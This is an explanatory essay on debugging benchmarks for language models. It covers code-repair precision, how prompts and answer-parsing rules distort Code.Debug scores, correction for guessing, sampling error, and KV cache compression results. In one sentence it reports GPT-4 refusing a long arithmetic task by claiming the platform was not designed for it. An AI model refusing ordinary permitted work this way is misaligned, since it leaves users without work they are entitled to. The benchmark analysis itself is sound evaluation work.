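Its developers planted one to four separate bugs in programs whose correct versions they had, so they knew which lines a repair needed to change. They then calculated recall and precision. Recall is the share of bugs that the model repaired. To check each bug, a program combines the model's edits nearest to that bug with the known repairs for all the other bugs, then runs the tests. Precision is the share of the model's changed lines that were needed for the repairs.

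Suppose the shop package has two bugs, each on one line. A model changes eight lines, including those two, and the program passes all its tests. The model's recall is 100%, but its precision is only 2/8, or 25%. The benchmark is a little more lenient, because if a model's repair needs up to two more lines than the original repair, those lines also count as necessary.

The developers told every model to make as few changes as possible. On 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, the results included:

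| Model | Programs passing all tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 77.2% | 65.8% |

GPT-5.1-Codex scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but about 60% of the lines it changed didn't need changing, compared with 28% for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the most tests but had the second-lowest precision in the table.

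Newer models showed the same split on a smaller set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some of them from real repositories. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of the programs with a precision of 60.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both measures, at 85.1% and 77.8%, so a high pass rate doesn't require unnecessary edits.

More attempts and feedback raised the pass rates but didn't make the edits more precise. Models got up to three tries, and in one version they also saw the tests and error messages. Even Claude Code, a full coding agent, reached a precision of only about 50%.

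To make the single-line set harder, the developers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly, leaving 5,751. Average precision on ordinary single-line bugs would therefore be higher than on this set. Recall can also be too low for a model that rewrites a lot, because the scoring program may fail to match its edits to the original bugs.

The developers call this behaviour regeneration, meaning that the model rewrites the solution instead of repairing it. But they also inspected patches that passed the tests, and where every bug was repaired but precision was imperfect, complete rewrites accounted for only 7.8% of the unnecessary edits. About two thirds changed blocks of code that were already correct, and another 10% added checks that the program didn't need. In 1.9% of cases, the extra edits repaired real bugs that were already in the supposedly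 correct program.

Low precision doesn't prove that a model failed to find the bug either. A programmer may know which line is wrong and still tidy the code around it. When the developers' instructions let models edit freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, though its ability to find bugs presumably hadn't changed. So neither a passing test suite nor a large edit shows whether the model located the bug. To find out, a tester has to ask for the location directly, as Code.Debug does.

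## How the prompt and the scoring rule shape the result

In Code.Debug, the model receives instructions both before and after the package. Zhang and colleagues first tell it that "ONLY ONE function in the large project" has a deliberate, obvious error, that four options will narrow the search, and that it should eventually answer with a single letter. The package, the question and the four function names follow. They then instruct the model to find the four functions, repeat their content and inspect the code before choosing A, B, C or D.

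A model that follows these instructions on the shop package copies out `Cart.total`, `Receipt.line`, `Tax.apply` and `Tax.rate`, comments on them, and ends with C. A scoring program then has to find that C in a reply full of code and other capital letters. If the program misses it, the model gets no credit for finding the bug.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt for each combination of model and task and tuned it on short dummy examples. A prompt that produces correctly formatted answers on a short file may work less well when 115,000 tokens of code come between the request for a single letter and the reply.

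### The instruction to repeat the code

Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction to repeat the functions by running GPT-4 on Code.Debug with two prompts. One asked it to think step by step and then answer. The other, which used a technique they call context recalling, asked it to locate the four functions, repeat their content, inspect the code and then answer. They report in their February 2024 preprint that accuracy rose from 15.74% (62 correct answers) with the first prompt to 39.59% (156) with the second.

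The version published that August gives the higher figure as 37.06%, or 146 correct answers, and leaves the lower one unchanged. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why there are ten fewer correct answers. They could have run the test again or scored the same replies differently. With either figure, the instruction more than doubled the score.

Their explanation is that a model may reason better if it first copies the relevant text into its output. This fits the order of the prompt, since GPT-4 sees the four function names only after the code. Copying out the functions puts them together, close to where the model has to judge them. GPT-4 was also good at retrieving text from long inputs, with 89% of look-ups correct in the benchmark's long list of key-value pairs.

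But 15.74% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which would almost never produce as few as 62 correct answers. The difficulty of the bugs can't explain this, because a model that couldn't solve any of them could still guess.

The likely cause is a scoring rule that Zhang and colleagues give in a note to their results. If the model doesn't output one of the options, they count the reply as an empty prediction and give it zero. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 may often have discussed the project at length without choosing an option, or replied that it couldn't find an obvious error. In the benchmark's long arithmetic task, GPT-4 did tend to refuse under some prompts, claiming that the platform wasn't designed for such tasks.

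So the instruction to repeat the code may also have helped by giving GPT-4 a definite procedure that ended in a choice. The published scores can't separate better recall from more usable answers, because a score combines two quantities:

score = answer rate × accuracy when answering

The answer rate is the share of questions on which the scoring program finds a valid option in the reply. These invented figures both reproduce GPT-4's scores:

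| | Step-by-step prompt | Prompt to repeat the functions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer rate changes | 39% answered, 40% of those right: 15.7% | 99% answered, 40% of those right: 39.6% |
| Only the accuracy changes | 60% answered, 26% of those right: 15.7% | 60% answered, 66% of those right: 39.6% |

In the top row, GPT-4 is equally good at finding bugs under both prompts, but it answers more often when it repeats the code. In the bottom row, repeating the code improves its debugging from near guessing to fairly reliable.

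If GPT-4 did at least as well as guessing whenever it answered, at most about 63% of its replies to the step-by-step prompt contained an option that the program recognized. Under the other prompt, it scored clearly above 25%, so it must have found some of the bugs. It might have found just as many under the step-by-step prompt if it had always finished with a letter.

A test with four prompts would separate the effect of better recall from the effect of more valid answers. Two prompts would ask the model to repeat the functions and two wouldn't. One prompt in each pair would also require a last line in a fixed form, such as "Answer: C". If repeating the code still helped when nearly every reply had a valid last line, better recall would be the more likely reason. Counting the valid answers in the original replies would be quicker, but the paper doesn't report that count.

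### Scores below blind guessing

The published paper reports Code.Debug scores for eight models, and only GPT-4 scored above 25%, the chance level with four options. The same models also answered four-option multiple-choice questions about English novels.

| Model | Code.Debug, right out of 394 | Code.Debug score | Highest likely answer rate* | Score on novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 146 | 37.06% | 100% | 67.25% |
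| MiniCPM-2.4B | 87 | 22.08% | 88% | 29.69% |
| Kimi-Chat | 70 | 17.77% | 71% | 72.49% |
| Yi-34B | 55 | 13.96% | 56% | 38.43% |
| Yi-6B | 36 | 9.14% | 37% | 36.68% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29 | 7.36% | 29% | 10.48% |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 2.28% | 9% | 62.88% |
| YaRN-Mistral | 3 | 0.76% | 3% | 27.95% |

\* Four times the score, up to 100%. This assumes that the model does at least as well as blind guessing when it answers.

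Bad luck could explain MiniCPM's 22%, but not the six scores below it. (Kimi-Chat's score in the preprint was 18.02%, one more correct answer.)

Claude 2 answered nearly 63% of the questions about novels correctly, but only nine of the 394 debugging questions (about 2%). Length alone doesn't explain why it stopped giving usable answers, because the inputs for the novel questions were longer, at 184,400 tokens on average. The prompts also differed. For novels, the model had to reply with one letter and was told, "Don't say anything else." For Code.Debug, it had to copy out four functions first, which leaves much more room for a reply that the scoring program can't interpret.

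YaRN-Mistral's prompt had a more obvious problem. It instructed the model to repeat four functions but ended with "The correct option is:", which invites the model to answer with a letter right away. Zhang and colleagues also capped the reply at five tokens, which is enough for "C" but not for one line of most functions. On the novel questions, the prompt ended with the same words but didn't require the model to copy anything, and the cap was 40 tokens. YaRN-Mistral scored slightly above chance on those questions.

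Zhang and colleagues describe YaRN-Mistral as "exhibiting almost random performance in multiple areas". That fits its 27.95% on novels, but on Code.Debug it got about 95 fewer correct answers than random guessing would have.

How the models were run may also have affected the results. GPT-4 ran through OpenAI's programming interface, but each question for Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat was entered by hand on a web page. For Claude 2, this took three authors several weeks. A chat website can add instructions or limits that an outside tester can't see. According to the project documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, however, all three models ran through official programming interfaces with default settings. That documentation lists the Code.Debug scores of Claude 2 and YaRN-Mistral only as "< 5%".

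A low answer rate can make a capable model look like one that is guessing. Suppose two models take the full test:

- The first gives a valid letter for all 394 questions, guesses every time, and gets 98 right. Its score is 24.9%.
- The second gives a valid letter for only 196 questions and also gets 98 right. Its score is 24.9% too, but it is right half the time when it answers.

The first model needs to get better at reading code, and a new prompt may not help it much. The second probably finds many bugs but needs a better prompt.

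The scoring rule also favors guessing over an honest reply. If truncation removes `Tax.apply` from the document, a model could correctly report that it can't find one of the four functions. That reply scores zero, while a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average. A model that guesses can therefore outscore one that doesn't, even if both find the same number of bugs.

### Finding one letter in a long reply

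Suppose a model answers the shop question like this:

> A. `Cart.total` adds up the prices correctly. B. `Receipt.line` formats one line and is fine. C. `Tax.apply` uses `percent`, which has no value. D. `Tax.rate` returns a rate for each country and is fine. The deliberate error is in `Tax.apply`.

A person can see that the model chose C. Whether a program does depends on its parsing rule, the rule for extracting an answer from the text:

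| Parsing rule | Option found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be one letter | None | Wrong |
| Take the first separate capital letter from A to D | A | Wrong |
| Take the last separate capital letter from A to D | D | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "Answer:" | None | Wrong |
| Take the last function name that matches an option | `Tax.apply`, so C | Right |
| Accept the reply if the right option appears anywhere | C | Right |

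The first four rules mark a correct reply wrong. Taking the first letter has another weakness in English, because a reply that starts "A close look at the code shows" would be scored as choosing option A. Taking the last letter works well if the model ends with its choice, but fails if the model then adds a remark about why D was tempting.

Counting a reply as correct if the right option appears anywhere in it is much worse for this benchmark. The prompt asks the model to repeat all four functions, so nearly every reply that follows the prompt contains the right name, and a model that chose B every time could still score close to 100%.

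A developer of Inspect Evals, the public library that includes Code.Debug, ran into this problem on another InfiniteBench task, in which the model had to name a character whose name was missing from a film script. Under a rule that accepted the right answer anywhere in the reply, the "ace" in "replaced" counted as correct when the character was called Ace.

Stricter scoring rules are also common. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Evaluator software describes one function that takes a letter from patterns like "Answer: X" and another that compares the whole reply with the expected answer, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. The second would accept "c." for "C" but not a full explanation that ended in C.

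Zhang and colleagues describe their scoring as exact match and say it depends on the prompt templates and how the program parses the answers. They acknowledge that it may need to be redesigned for new models. The paper doesn't list the phrasings that count as an answer. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, the scoring can't have required a bare letter, because every reply would have started with copied code and so scored zero under that rule.

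The scorer also has to match letters to function names. The data file allows several text strings as the answer to each question, and Code.Debug's answers average 4.8 tokens, which is too long for a single letter but about right for a name like `Tax.apply`. Since the model is instructed to reply with a letter, a scorer that compared the reply only with the stored name would mark a correct "C" wrong. A fair scorer should accept either the letter or the name, and reject a reply in which the two don't match.

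A second language model could extract the answers from the replies. This would avoid most of these traps, because the model could match a reply that the error "is in `Tax.apply`" to option C, but it would add cost and occasional mistakes of its own. Requiring a fixed last line and checking only that line is simpler, and every reply without such a line then lowers the answer rate.

### Running the test again

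The Inspect Evals developer also had trouble with the original Code.Debug prompt, because the models' replies contained so much extra text that they were hard to score accurately. The developer rewrote the prompt to ask more explicitly for a single letter. After that, the results were "directionally in line" with those of Zhang and colleagues, though Inspect Evals doesn't give the scores from before or after the change.

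The new prompt makes scoring more reliable, but it may also change the task. When a model returns only a letter, its reply leaves out the four functions, and Zhang and colleagues credit writing these out first with more than doubling GPT-4's score. A reasoning model can still write them out before its final reply, but a model that answers immediately can't. Scores from the two prompts therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the questions and the model are the same.

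LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for testing models on long inputs, provides a clearer example of disagreement. Its developers ran InfiniteBench again on ChatGLM3-6B-128K, a small open model, and set their results beside the official ones. These are the tasks for which both sources give an exact score:

| Task | Official score | LOOM-Scope's score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a repeated number | 80.68% | 80.68% |
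| Find a pass key | 92.21% | 94.05% |
| Find a ranked number in a list | 7.71% | 9.22% |
| Choose the broken function (Code.Debug) | 7.36% | 28.05% |
| Choose an answer about a novel | 10.48% | 39.74% |

LOOM-Scope's scores are within two points of the official ones where the answer was a number, but nearly four times as high on both multiple-choice tasks. If LOOM-Scope's developers had simply run the model better on long inputs, the scores for finding a pass key or a ranked number should also have risen sharply. This suggests that the official run lost many multiple-choice answers because of the prompt or the parsing rule.

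The chat format is one possible cause. Many chat models are built to receive the user's message inside special markers, and they may ramble or continue the document without them. LOOM-Scope has a setting that applies the right format for each model, but its documentation doesn't explain the gap. The scores for free-text answers to questions about novels and for summaries of novels were also higher than the official ones, which is consistent with a general problem in how ChatGLM3 produced its replies.

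The new Code.Debug score of 28.05% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 394, since 110 would give 27.92% and 111 would give 28.17%. LOOM-Scope may have left out some questions or calculated its average in another way.

ChatGLM3's score rose from 7% to 28%, which is close enough to the 25% expected by chance that the model may have been guessing throughout. The rise probably came from the rerun turning unusable replies into usable guesses, not from better debugging. On the novel questions, however, 39.74% is well above chance, so the official score there had understated the model's ability.

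### Correcting for guessing

Even when a model answers every question, some of its correct answers will be lucky. The usual correction starts from a simple assumption: for each question, the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25.

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

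Corrected for guessing among four options, GPT-4's score of 39.59% in the preprint becomes (0.3959 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 19%. The published score of 37.06% becomes 16%. On this estimate, GPT-4 found the bug in fewer than one in five questions and guessed on the rest. ChatGLM3's score of 28.05% in LOOM-Scope becomes 4%, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few questions.

GPT-4 scored 15.74% under the step-by-step prompt, and the formula converts that score to −12%. The share of questions a model can answer without guessing can't be negative, so the assumption must be wrong in this case. Either GPT-4 didn't guess on the other questions, or the program failed to recognize its guesses.

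If the tester knows how often the model chose a valid option, a small change to the scoring can correct for guessing. Each correct answer earns one mark, each wrong choice loses a third of a mark, and a reply with no valid option earns nothing. Blind guessing among four options then averages zero, because one correct guess offsets three wrong ones. Dividing the total by the number of questions estimates the share the model could answer without guessing.

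GPT-4's answer rate under the better prompt isn't in the paper, and the estimate depends heavily on it:

| Assumed answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Estimated share of all bugs that GPT-4 found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 19% |
| 80% | 49% | 26% |
| 60% | 66% | 33% |
| 40% | 99% | 39% |

The same 39.59% score could therefore come from a model that found a fifth of the bugs and guessed often, or from one that found two fifths and rarely guessed.

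The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options is also too simple. A model that could always rule out two easy distractors and then guessed would score 50%, and the formula would give 33% as the share of answers it knew. That figure is useful, but it isn't the share of bugs the model found.

A preference for one letter can also distort the result if the right answers aren't spread evenly. If C were right for 30% of the questions, a model that always chose C would score 30%, and after the correction it would appear to have found 7% of the bugs without reading any code. Rotating the options would remove this effect.

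The correction for guessing is most useful for scores near 25%. A reader might take an uncorrected 40% to mean that the model can solve two bugs in five, when the evidence may support only one in five. The correction matters less for high scores, such as 90%, which becomes 87%.

### What to publish with the score

Readers need the exact prompt, including whether the model had to repeat the functions and how long its reply could be. They also need whatever the tester knows about the chat format and any hidden instructions. The tester should also report how many documents were truncated and how many of those lost the broken function. The parsing rule is best published as code, with a few difficult replies and the option it extracts from each.

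The answer rate should appear next to the score, as in this invented example: "The model gave a valid option for 371 of 394 questions (94%) and chose correctly on 212. Its score was 54%, its accuracy when answering was 57%, and its score after correction for guessing was 40%." The reader can see that missing answers lowered the score only slightly, and that the model probably found fewer than half of the bugs.

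Any rescaling needs an explanation too. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a post on a Hugging Face forum, a user asked for help matching the scores on the company's leaderboard. The leaderboard rescales each score between a lower and an upper bound, much like a correction for guessing. For a test called IFEval, the user expected the rescaling only to turn a fraction into a percentage. But the leaderboard showed 25.19, while the results file contained 18.48% and 31.89%. The leaderboard seems to have averaged these two figures, since their mean is 25.19%.

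Publishing the raw replies would let other people check all of this without paying to run the model again. They could apply a different parsing rule, count the replies with no valid option, and read some of those to see whether the model had refused, reached the length limit, or named the right function in a form the program didn't recognize.

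## What published scores show and how finely they separate models

Even if the scoring program reads every reply correctly, a Code.Debug percentage is only an estimate. Zhang and colleagues could have broken other functions in other packages, and a different set of 394 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, it is

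√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 394).

At chance level, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 394) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors above and below the score. It is the conventional range for the score the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions.

| Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 points | 20.7% to 29.3% |
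| 34% | 2.4 points | 29.3% to 38.7% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 45.1% to 54.9% |
| 75% | 2.2 points | 70.7% to 79.3% |
| 86% | 1.7 points | 82.6% to 89.4% |
| 95% | 1.1 points | 92.8% to 97.2% |

One question is worth 0.25 percentage points, so the second decimal place in a published score adds no information about the model's ability. Readers can still use it to work out the number of correct answers. For example, a score of 34.26% can only come from 135 correct answers.

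A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models both score about 34% and nobody knows which questions each got right, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±6.6 points. Reducing it to ±2 would take roughly 4,300 questions. The 10% sample used to test KV² has only about 39 questions, so each one is worth 2.6 points, and the margin on a single score near chance is about ±14 points.

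These margins are minimums. The formula treats the questions as independent, but questions made from releases of the same package would not be. It also leaves out the effects of the prompt, truncation and the parsing rule.

### Differences of one or two questions

Papers on KV cache compression often report differences much smaller than these margins. Chen and colleagues tested NestedKV on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with inputs cut to 40,000 tokens. With its full cache, the model scored 34.26%. With NestedKV removing 25%, 50% and 75% of the cache, it scored 33.76%, 34.01% and 31.22%. Converted to correct answers out of 394, the results for NestedKV and five older methods are:

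| Method | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestedKV | 133 | 134 | 123 |
| KeyDiff | 124 | 127 | 122 |
| SnapKV | 128 | 119 | 111 |
| StreamingLLM | 128 | 126 | 116 |
| Expected Attention | 126 | 120 | 111 |
| PyramidKV | 104 | 94 | 105 |

The full cache gave 135 correct answers, and blind guessing would give 98 or 99.

In Chen and colleagues' table, all three of NestedKV's scores are below Full KV's 34.26%, although the text describes them as "slightly exceeding even Full KV". PyramidKV is 8 to 10 points below the full cache, which contradicts their report that every method stays within a few points of it. NestedKV does have the highest score of the six methods at each level, as they say, but at 75% it leads KeyDiff by only one question.

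All 18 compressed scores are below the full-cache score, but this is weaker evidence of a real loss than it looks because all 18 are compared with the same full-cache run. If that run happened to include five or six extra lucky guesses, compression would look worse in every comparison.

The clearest difference in the table is between PyramidKV and the full cache. With only a quarter of the cache removed, PyramidKV gave 31 fewer correct answers (7.9 points), which is more than sampling error would normally produce. Its scores of 24% to 27% are about what a model would get by guessing.

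### A model that is guessing has little to lose

Chen and colleagues attribute the small losses on Code.Debug to its format, which only requires the model to choose one option. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B scored close to chance even before compression. After correcting for guessing, its score of 34.26% corresponds to knowing the answer to about 49 questions and guessing on the other 345. If compression destroyed everything the model knew about the code, its score would fall by only about 9 points, to the 25% expected from guessing.

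The losses are more substantial when measured against that 9-point range. Removing 75% of the cache with NestedKV reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 9.3 points above chance to 6.2, a loss of about a third. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, the same amount of compression reduced the model's score from 85.8% to 73.1% at 32,000 tokens, a loss of about 15%. The Code.Debug estimate is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to think the task is unusually resistant to compression.

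StreamingLLM is a good test of this because it discards text by a crude rule, keeping only the first few tokens and the most recent stretch. With 75% of the cache removed, the model has lost its stored results for most of the first three quarters of the package. If bugs are spread evenly and the model can recognize only those in the part it keeps, it should find the bug in about 12 questions instead of 49, and guessing on the rest would bring its total to about 108 correct answers. It got 116, which is within one standard error of that prediction. A fall of less than 5 points is therefore compatible with losing three quarters of the questions the model could answer without guessing. However, the model reads the whole input before StreamingLLM discards anything, so what it stored about later tokens may preserve some information about earlier ones.

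The problem is worse in Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowKV*. ShadowKV compresses part of the cache, moves the rest to cheaper memory, and fetches only a small selection for each new token. Its Code.Debug results were:

| Model | Full cache | ShadowKV | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-1M | 24.36% | 23.86% | −2 |
| GLM-4-9B-1M | 30.20% | 30.46% | +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.07% | 21.07% | 0 |
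| Yi-9B-200K | 21.57% | 20.56% | −4 |

Only GLM-4 scored above chance with its full cache, and only slightly. The other three models showed no sign of being able to find the bugs, so their unchanged scores are no evidence that ShadowKV preserved the information needed to find them.

Scores did fall on other tasks in the same experiment. Under ShadowKV, Llama-3.1-8B's score for finding a repeated number fell from 99.66% to 94.41%, while its Code.Debug score did not change. GLM-4 fell from 39.5% to 32.5% on identifying a missing character name in dialogue. The models had no general difficulty with multiple choice, since all four scored between 61% and 69% on the questions about novels. Those scores were high enough for a loss to show, so ShadowKV's near-identical results on that task for three of the four models are much better evidence in its favour than the Code.Debug results.

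A good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *The risk of KV cache compression* that a cache that compresses accurately for one set of queries may be hard to compress for another.

### Counting the answers that change

Published percentages don't show how many individual answers changed between two runs. Llama-3-8B-1M went from 96 correct answers to 94 with ShadowKV compression. It may have lost two correct answers and left the rest unchanged. But if it was guessing on every question and guessed again independently with compression, about 72 right answers would have become wrong and about 74 wrong ones would have become right.

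A paired count can. The tester runs the same questions with and without compression and records how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Questions with the same result both times drop out. If compression has no real effect, the changes should go in either direction equally often, like coin tosses, and the exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For NestedKV's fall from 135 to 123, the published totals would fit any of these invented splits:

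| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Probability if compression has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.0005 |
| 22 | 10 | 12 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.18 |

The two scores are the same in every row, but the first split would be clear evidence of damage and the last weak evidence.

In *KVDiagnosis*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2027) built a benchmark around such paired records. They ran Qwen3-8B on 2,600 prompts, first with the full cache and then with each of eight compression methods at up to three strengths. At the lightest setting, four methods scored within 0.3 points of the full cache, but the share of previously correct answers that they turned wrong ranged from 0.8% to 2.0%.

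Methods with similar averages also failed on largely different questions. SnapKV and another method, TOVA, averaged 84.8% and 85.7% over all settings. Qiu and colleagues found that, in 11 of 12 combinations of task and setting, fewer than 40% of the prompts broken by either method were broken by both.

They also used the McNemar test to check a possible cause. For 96 answers that compression had made wrong, they artificially increased the model's attention to the tokens that held the evidence, which corrected 28. Increasing attention to the same number of unrelated tokens corrected six. Five answers were corrected by both changes, leaving 23 corrected only by the first and one only by the second. A split that uneven would happen by chance about three times in a million.

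KVDiagnosis covers synthetic retrieval and questions about documents, where lucky guesses are rare. On Code.Debug, guesses would add a lot of noise to the paired counts. If Qwen3-4B kept all 49 answers it knew and only its guesses changed, about 65 answers could switch from right to wrong and about 65 from wrong to right. For a model that scores 86%, about 14 could switch each way. So a tester needs both paired counts and a model that does well on the task before compression. Asking each question four times with the options rotated would reduce the noise further.

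### Scores of newer models

The benchmark does show losses clearly with stronger models. Ji and colleagues tested four models with downloadable weights, all released in 2025 or 2026. Each model received the full prompt, up to a limit, and then two versions shortened to about 16,000 tokens. A small model selected which text to keep in both. One version was made with speculative prefill, the method that Upasani and colleagues used, in which the small model has no special training. The other was made with LongAttnComp, which gives the small model an extra layer trained to recognize relevant passages.

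| Model | Limit for full prompt | Full prompt | Speculative prefill | LongAttnComp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120,000 tokens | 86.0% | 52.3% | 80.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 152,000 tokens | 83.8% | 57.1% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 120,000 tokens | 74.4% | 62.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | 67.5% | 59.1% | 65.5% |

\* The version that scored highest with DeepSeek-R1.

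GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has the highest score in these compression papers, reported as 86.00% (presumably rounded from 339 correct answers, or 86.04%). Corrected for guessing, its score is about 81%, compared with 16% to 19% for GPT-4 in 2024, a large improvement even allowing for differences in prompts and scoring. The score is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do, because the four models tested are not the strongest available and the tester removed the middle of any document above the length limit.

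The order of the four models is only partly reliable. GPT-OSS-120B leads MiniMax-M2.5 by nine questions, which is well within sampling error, and MiniMax could take in more of the text. Both score clearly higher than DeepSeek-R1. The two DeepSeek models differ by 6.9 points, which is close to the smallest difference detectable with 394 questions without paired counts of which questions each model answered correctly.

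LongAttnComp scored above the full prompt on Code.Debug with only one of four models, although Ji and colleagues conclude that it "matches or exceeds full-context accuracy" there. That model, DeepSeek-R1, gained ten questions, which could be luck. The same version of LongAttnComp scored lower than the full prompt with the other three, by 23 questions for GPT-OSS-120B, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6 for MiniMax. The GPT-OSS loss is large enough that it is probably real. LongAttnComp still beat speculative prefill by 6 to 28 points, and for three of the four models that difference is much too large to be sampling error.

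The order of the models also changes in the speculative prefill column. GPT-OSS-120B drops from first to last, and DeepSeek-R1 rises from third to first. The same small model selected the text for all four, so they should have received nearly the same passages. A model can't find a bug in code it doesn't receive, which may be why the scores are much closer together. That doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B did worst. Some models may be better at choosing from incomplete evidence, or more willing to guess when a function is missing.

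In 2024, the benchmark was too hard to distinguish most models. As scores rise, fewer questions are left to separate the best models, and the benchmark may soon be too easy to distinguish them. A model that scores 86% misses 55 questions, some of which may be mislabeled or missing the broken function because of truncation. Two models scoring 95% and 97% would differ by about eight questions.

### The effect of length

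Code.Debug has no short version for comparison, but Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length directly in 2024, with syntax errors in stacked code samples. Six of the eleven models scored as follows:

| Model | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 79% | 84% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 84% | 79% | 72% | 61% | 46% |
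| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 60% | 50% | 47% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 43% | 43% | 29% | 13% | 6% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and both Claude models scored nearly the same at 500 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens their scores ranged from 18% to 74%. A test on short files alone would have missed this difference. Models with larger context windows did not reliably score higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro (one million tokens) and Claude 3 Opus (200,000) both scored well below GPT-4o (128,000).

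The smaller changes in score are unreliable. Lee and colleagues describe 25 trials per score (five repetitions at each of five depths), which gives a margin of about ±15 points around 82%. GPT-4o's fall from 82% to 74% would be a difference of two answers. However, most of the scores aren't multiples of 4%, as they should be with 25 trials, so the true number of trials is unclear. Claude 3 Opus's fall of 66 points is far too large to be chance. The general effect of length is also convincing, because all eleven models did worse at the longest length they attempted than at 500 tokens.

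Why length mattered so much is less clear. The prompt asked for a line number and an error type, and its two worked examples contained no reasoning, so models would tend to answer immediately. A model that can check the code piece by piece before answering might lose much less accuracy as the code gets longer. Lee and colleagues also conclude that searching code is harder than searching prose, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored five to ten times lower on their test than on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through long texts. But that comparison covers only one model, and the two tests set different tasks. The scores may be lower because the model had to name both an exact line and one of seven error types, which could be hard in any kind of text.

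### Position and type of bug

Many of the models found bugs more easily near the start or end of the document than in the middle. Each model had only about 30 trials at each depth, so the evidence for any one model is weak, but the pattern appeared in several. If it also holds for Code.Debug, models are more likely to miss bugs in the middle both because of their position and because truncation removes the middle first.

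Missing quotation marks were the hardest error on average and mismatched brackets the second hardest, but the difficulty varied widely between models. GPT-4o identified 96% of mismatched brackets and Claude 3 Opus 23%. On missing quotation marks, GPT-4o scored 18% and the older GPT-4 Turbo 59%, although GPT-4o was better overall. With about 21 trials for each type, a 20-point difference could be chance, but these differences are 73 and 41 points. A benchmark with many missing quotation marks could therefore rank these models differently from one with many mismatched brackets, even if both contained only syntax errors.

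*RepoDebug* has results for a wider range of errors, with separate scores for naming the type of error and for giving its line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were the best two models at naming the type:

| Error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: line | DeepSeek-R1: type | DeepSeek-R1: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 54.2% | 11.2% | 60.2% | 5.9% |
| Reference | 39.9% | 11.7% | 33.0% | 4.7% |
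| Logic | 51.2% | 6.9% | 51.5% | 3.0% |
| Several at once | 3.7% | 0.1%* | 1.1% | 1.0%* |

\* All the faulty lines. Claude found at least one of them in 24.8% of these files, and DeepSeek-R1 in 11.3%.

RepoDebug concludes that syntax errors are the easiest. This holds for identifying the error type, although Claude scored only three points lower on logic errors, and the test set has just 334 of those. When locating the faulty line, Claude did about equally well on syntax and reference errors.

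The larger difference is between the two tasks, classifying errors and locating them. DeepSeek-R1 identified the right type for 60% of syntax errors but the right line for only 6%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a much smaller model, identified the right type for just 13% but the right line for 7%. A high score for classifying errors therefore did not indicate that a model could locate them.

File length explains only part of this. Claude identified every faulty line in 13.1% of cases for files under 500 tokens, compared with 9.4% for files of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Both rates are low for files that would fit on a page or two. Miscounting lines may have contributed, since a model that recognizes a missing bracket but reports line 42 instead of line 43 gets no credit for the location. RepoDebug also reports that models often listed errors that weren't there. Code.Debug would not reveal either weakness,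 because its models only choose among four options.

RepoDebug's sampling error is hard to judge because the benchmark uses dozens of versions of each of 115 original files, and results on versions of the same file are not independent. For a score of 11.2% on about 2,900 syntax errors, the standard formula, which assumes independence, gives a margin of about ±1 point. In the extreme case, if a model succeeded or failed on all versions of a file together, the margin would be nearly ±6 points.

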